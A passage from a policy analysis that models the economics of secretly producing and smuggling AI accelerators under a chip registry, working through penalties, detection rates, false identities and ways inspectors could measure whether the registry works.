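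The plant's location affects how much it would benefit. A plant in a member state would have to get its chips across the same borders as the smugglers, and a customs officer who looks up serial numbers would stop a crate of unregistered accelerators as readily as a crate of stolen ones. It would gain from the higher price but also face higher costs. A plant in the buyer's own country would have no border to cross, so it could keep almost the whole price increase.

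### What keeps the price down

Lack of manufacturer support seems to deter few buyers beyond the registry's reach. Chinese companies kept paying more for smuggled chips even though Nvidia has called data centers built from them a "dead-end". Dell said it had ended sales and support in Russia in February 2022, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, but Russian traders bought more than 1,000 of its servers two years later. Support may matter more for the newest systems, such as liquid-cooled racks of 72 chips, which are harder to maintain than a single server.

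Fraud probably lowers offers more. If one seller in five took the money and delivered nothing, a buyer who had to pay in advance would offer at most about $45,700 for a chip worth $57,100. Fake hardware is also a risk, as the alleged replicas in the Supermicro case show. A careful buyer can reduce both risks by running the server before paying. An undeclared chip would pass that test but fail an attestation check. If buyers outside the registry's reach came to rely on attestation to spot fakes, undeclared chips would sell for less even where no law requires a registry entry.

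Some Chinese companies may still be able to rent servers abroad instead of buying smuggled ones. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* describes the November rule's 90-day compliance period. That period runs until mid-February 2027, so the rule's full effect on demand for smuggled chips may not show up until then.

Domestic chips could lower prices for longer, but Chinese companies apparently lacked good substitutes for American chips in the spring of 2026, when they were paying nearly twice the American price for servers that came without support. Epoch AI also estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing capacity. Both findings are hard to reconcile with Brookings' argument that Chinese companies no longer need American chips and that the reported evasion is too small to show real dependence.

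But Brookings may be right about the direction. Semafor reported that by April some of China's biggest technology firms were scrambling for Huawei chips, after a new AI model suggested that the chips could perform very well. 方 reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun to move their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips. The main obstacle in mid-2026 was supply. Tom's Hardware wrote that output of Huawei's Ascend 950PR was still limited and that the chip's software trailed Nvidia's by a wide margin.

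If Huawei solves these problems, buyers in China whom the registry cannot reach will pay much less for an undeclared Nvidia-class chip. A plant that takes a year to make and sell a secret batch would run the risk of prices falling before it sold the chips. A production cap that included China would reduce that risk, because it would also limit Huawei's output and keep substitutes scarce.

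## How much a registry cuts the gain from secret production

Most of the examples so far involve a secret run of 10,000 chips, few enough for out-of-reach buyers to buy them all. A plant with a larger run would have to sell some chips to reachable buyers, and a registry cuts its income from those sales much more.

This example assumes that reachable buyers would pay $63,400 for an extra chip without a registry and $10,600 with one, as in the earlier case of a 20 percent yearly chance of discovery and a $50,000 fine. It also assumes that out-of-reach buyers want at most 100,000 chips and pay $125,000 for each, which is one-eighth of the April 2026 price of a B300 server in China reported in The Standard. The totals below are calculated from these assumptions and are not forecasts.

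### Revenue from small and large runs

The plant sells to out-of-reach buyers first because they pay more. If it makes n chips, those buyers want D of them, and reachable buyers pay v for each of the rest, a run larger than D earns

125,000 × D + v × (n − D)

A run of D chips or fewer earns $125,000 for every chip, and v drops out.

| Size of run | Out-of-reach demand | Revenue without a registry | Revenue with a registry | Reduction |
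|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100,000 | $1.25 billion | $1.25 billion | None |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | $12.5 billion | $12.5 billion | None |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | $69.6 billion | $22.0 billion | 68% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | $7.0 billion | $2.2 billion | 68% |

The reduction is the same in the last two rows because out-of-reach buyers take a tenth of the run in both. A registry's effect on revenue therefore depends on how large the run is relative to out-of-reach demand.

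The largest run, a million chips, would be hard for a plant to keep secret because it would add 5 percent to the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* counts as shipped by late 2025. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be harder to obtain than plant capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for tracking chip components puts the world HBM market at $35 billion in 2025 and estimates that four American chip designers took 97 percent of the supply in that year's last quarter.

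A million chips with as much memory as Nvidia's B200 would need about $3.6 billion of HBM at 2025 prices, including the HBM lost in failed packages. This is a tenth of that year's HBM market. A run of 100,000 would need about $360 million, slightly more than all the memory that Epoch AI could not attribute to the four designers in that quarter. A run of 10,000 would need $36 million.

### Subtracting the cost of production

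The earlier examples assumed that a chip costs $6,250 to make. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives a similar figure for a real accelerator. The memory costs $2,900, packaging $1,100 and the logic die only $900. Failed packages add about $1,000, because the plant can't recover the memory and logic inside them.

The $6,400 estimate leaves out research and development, as Epoch AI notes, but a plant copying an existing design would not have to pay for that again. The estimate values each silicon wafer at $17,000, roughly what a customer would pay for one, so it already includes most of what the plant gives up by not selling the wafer to a phone company.

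If each chip costs the plant $6,400, a registry cuts its profit on a sale to a reachable buyer by 93 percent, from $57,000 to $4,200. The sale would lose money if the price fell below $6,400, which would require raising the fine on the buyer from $50,000 to about $58,700.

Seizures at the plant would have a similar effect. If inspectors have a 30 percent chance of taking the chips before the plant sells them, the plant can expect to receive $7,420 on average for a chip priced at $10,600, which leaves about $1,000 after costs.

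More expensive memory could also eliminate the profit. Making a chip like the B200 would cost $10,600 if the price of HBM rose from the $15 a gigabyte that Epoch AI assumed to about $32. Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* reports a bank's forecast of $53 a gigabyte in 2027 for HBM4, the next generation. At that price, the 288 gigabytes in one of Nvidia's new Rubin chips would cost about $15,300. Buyers would also pay more for a Rubin than for a chip like the B200, so the forecast doesn't mean secret production would lose money. But a plant buying memory in secret would probably pay more than the market price, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three major suppliers as effectively sold out.

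### The penalty needed to deter each run

With a 30 percent chance of detection, the penalty that deters a risk-neutral plant is its gain divided by 0.3.

| Size of run | Out-of-reach demand | Gain without / with a registry | Penalty needed without / with a registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100,000 | $1.19 billion / same | $4.0 billion / same |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | $11.9 billion / same | $39.5 billion / same |
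| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | $63.2 billion / $15.6 billion | $211 billion / $52 billion |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | $6.3 billion / $1.6 billion | $21 billion / $5.2 billion |

The 30 percent is a guess. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate used detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud as comparisons. Neither involves inspectors stationed at a factory, who might detect considerably more.

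Whether a plant could pay these sums depends on its legal business. TSMC took in about $63.5 billion in revenue in 2025 from wafers made on its two most advanced groups of processes, according to quarterly figures in Epoch AI's dataset. A penalty of $4 billion is about three weeks of that revenue, and $39.5 billion is about seven and a half months. The threat of a long ban on legal production could therefore deter a company like TSMC from either of the smaller runs, even without a registry. The ban would have to last longer than these periods, because profit is smaller than revenue. A small plant with few legal customers has less to lose, and no court could collect $39.5 billion from it.

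A single large penalty also gives a plant that has decided to cheat no reason to make fewer chips, if the fine and the chance of detection stay the same whatever the size of the run. A fine on the plant for each undeclared chip avoids this. At a 30 percent chance of detection, the fine needed to make sales to reachable buyers unprofitable would be $14,000 per chip with a registry and $190,000 without one. For sales to out-of-reach buyers, it would be about $395,000 with or without a registry.

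Larger runs are also easier to detect, since they need more memory, staff and buyers. Suppose the plant faces a fixed penalty of $30 billion, which is too small to deter a run of 100,000 chips. With a registry, expanding the run to a million adds only $3.8 billion to the gain, so the plant would stop at 100,000 if the extra chips raised its chance of getting caught from 30 to 43 percent. Without a registry, the extra chips would add $51 billion, and the plant would make them even if the larger run were certain to be detected. In this example, the registry makes the secret run smaller but doesn't prevent it.

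### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the next table changes one assumption in the million-chip run. The discovery rate is a reachable buyer's chance of getting caught each year, and the fine is what that buyer pays.

| Change | Gain without a registry | Gain with a registry | Reduction | Penalty needed with a registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $63.2 billion | $15.6 billion | 75% | $52 billion |
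| Discovery rate of 10%, not 20% | $63.2 billion | $33.9 billion | 46% | $113 billion |
| Discovery rate of 5% | $63.2 billion | $45.0 billion | 29% | $150 billion |
| No fine, only confiscation | $63.2 billion | $37.2 billion | 41% | $124 billion |
| Fine of $72,000, not $50,000 | $63.2 billion | $11.9 billion | 81% | $40 billion |
| Out-of-reach demand of 10,000 | $57.6 billion | $5.3 billion | 91% | $18 billion |
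| Out-of-reach demand of 280,000 | $74.2 billion | $36.2 billion | 51% | $121 billion |
| Out-of-reach demand of 1 million | $118.6 billion | $118.6 billion | None | $395 billion |
| False identities for 10% of chips sold to reachable buyers | $63.2 billion | $20.1 billion | 68% | $67 billion |
| False identities for 50% of those chips | $63.2 billion | $38.1 billion | 40% | $127 billion |

With a $72,000 fine, reachable buyers would pay nothing, so the plant would make only the 100,000 chips it can sell elsewhere. A larger fine would not reduce the plant's gain any further.

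The demand figure of 280,000 is Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China in 2025. It is only a rough guide, because smugglers have already supplied those buyers, and nobody knows how many more chips the buyers would take at $125,000 each. If demand were near the top of Epoch AI's range, 751,000, the registry would reduce the gain from a million-chip run by only 13 percent.

The rows on false identities assume that each one costs $3,000, as in the earlier example, and lets the plant sell a chip at the full $63,400. Each false identity then adds $49,800 to the plant's gain. At the earlier estimate of 9,000 unreported failures a year, dead chips could supply identities for only 1 percent of the 900,000 chips, which would add about $450 million. To get false identities for 50 percent of the chips, the plant would need a corrupt official or manufacturer who could issue them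 in bulk. For a run of 10,000 chips sold entirely to reachable buyers, however, dead chips could supply 90 percent of the identities.

Better inspections of the plant help regardless of who buys the chips. Raising the chance of detection from 30 to 60 percent halves the penalty needed to deter each production run. For the smallest run, the penalty falls from $4.0 billion to $2.0 billion.

### What the example leaves out

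The example holds prices fixed, but adding 100,000 chips to a yearly flow of 280,000 would probably lower the price in China. The price would fall by 14 percent if the elasticity of demand were 2, and by 46 percent if the elasticity were 0.5, the figure for illegal drugs. The plant would then get about $107,000 or $68,000 a chip instead of $125,000.

The $125,000 also includes a share of the rest of the server. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* puts the 72 accelerators in a B300 rack at around $2.5 million, or about $34,700 each, while Tom's Hardware gives about $4 million for the whole rack. If the accelerators cost the same in an eight-chip server that sells for $550,000 in the United States, the other parts cost about $272,000. Subtracting that from the $1 million Chinese price leaves $91,000 a chip, before any middleman's margin. At that price, the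 penalty needed to deter a run of 100,000 chips falls from $39.5 billion to about $28 billion.

The example also ignores middlemen who would buy chips at $10,600 and resell them abroad. If they brought every price down to that level, selling a million chips would bring in $10.6 billion, less than selling 100,000 only to buyers beyond the registry's reach. Without a registry, the plant would earn far more by selling all one million at $63,400 each.

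These errors mostly make cheating look more profitable than it would be. But the example could also understate the profit, because it takes buyers' income from current rents, which would rise if a production cap made accelerators scarce. If a chip's yearly income doubled to $40,000, a reachable buyer facing the same $50,000 fine would pay about $45,100 for an undeclared one, more than four times as much as before.

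A fixed fine also has less effect on the price of better chips. The prices for reachable buyers are based roughly on H100 rents, while the price in China is for the newer B300. For a B300 that nets $50,000 a year, a reachable buyer would pay about $62,400 despite the fine. The fine would have to rise to $125,000 to lower the price by the same proportion as in the original example. A treaty could instead set the fine as a multiple of current rents.

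Finally, this example assumes that the plant's managers care only about money, unlike a government that wants the chips for itself. A smaller financial penalty would deter managers who also fear prison.

### Measuring whether a registry works

An official could not use this example to predict a plant's gain, because too many of the inputs are guesses. But several could be measured once a registry existed.

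The most direct measure is the price gap between two otherwise identical chips, one with valid papers and one without. In the example, the chip without papers sells for 83 percent less. The official would need to compare chips of the same model and condition, in the same city and week. Otherwise, local shortages could hide the discount. At the December 2026 prices in Freedom Bunker, a B300 without papers in Shenzhen costs at least 2.5 times as much as a registered one in the United States, because chips are scarce in China. That premium would make secret production more attractive.

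Undercover purchases would give more reliable figures than advertisements and would supply chips for investigators to examine.

A wide price gap between chips with and without papers can overstate how much a registry cuts the gain from secret production. If false papers are cheap, a plant would sell few chips without them, so investigators would also need to find out what false papers cost. They could also compare the price of a chip without papers with the current cost of making one. Epoch AI found that memory rose from 52 to 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips between early 2024 and late 2025, so this comparison would need frequent updates.

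Random return requests, which Avellar and Grunewald proposed as a check on individual chips, could also help estimate how many registry entries no longer have a working chip behind them, leaving their identities available for undeclared chips. The estimate would use the share of owners who fail to return the right chip. If 3,000 randomly chosen owners all returned the right chip, officials could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.1 percent of entries were false. In a registry of 20.2 million chips, that would still allow about 20,000 false entries, twice as many as a run of 10,000 undeclared chips would need.

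Officials could measure the discovery rate for reachable buyers by placing undeclared chips at cooperating data centers without telling the inspectors. If they found 10 of 50 chips within a year, the best estimate would be 20 percent, with a plausible range of about 10 to 34 percent. Cooperating sites are easier to inspect than a warehouse whose owner is hiding something, so the true rate would probably be lower.

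Scher and Thiergart describe a simple log in which data center operators record the main AI workloads on their chips. Inspectors could use the log to check whether a site does more computing than its declared chips allow, but operators could probably falsify it.

Officials should also compare the memory and wafers that factories produce with the number of declared chips. Public data can already reveal large discrepancies. Epoch AI could not attribute 36 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory from the last quarter of 2024, worth about $2.65 billion, to the four American designers. This fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before American export restrictions took effect that December. The memory in a run of 10,000 chips, worth $36 million, would be far too small to show up in such estimates, so inspectors would need the factories' own records.

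Koopmanschap and Barten treat the number of existing chips that nobody can account for as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That number should fall as owners enroll their old chips. But it would not include undeclared chips made after the count, so officials could see it fall every year while a secret plant kept producing.
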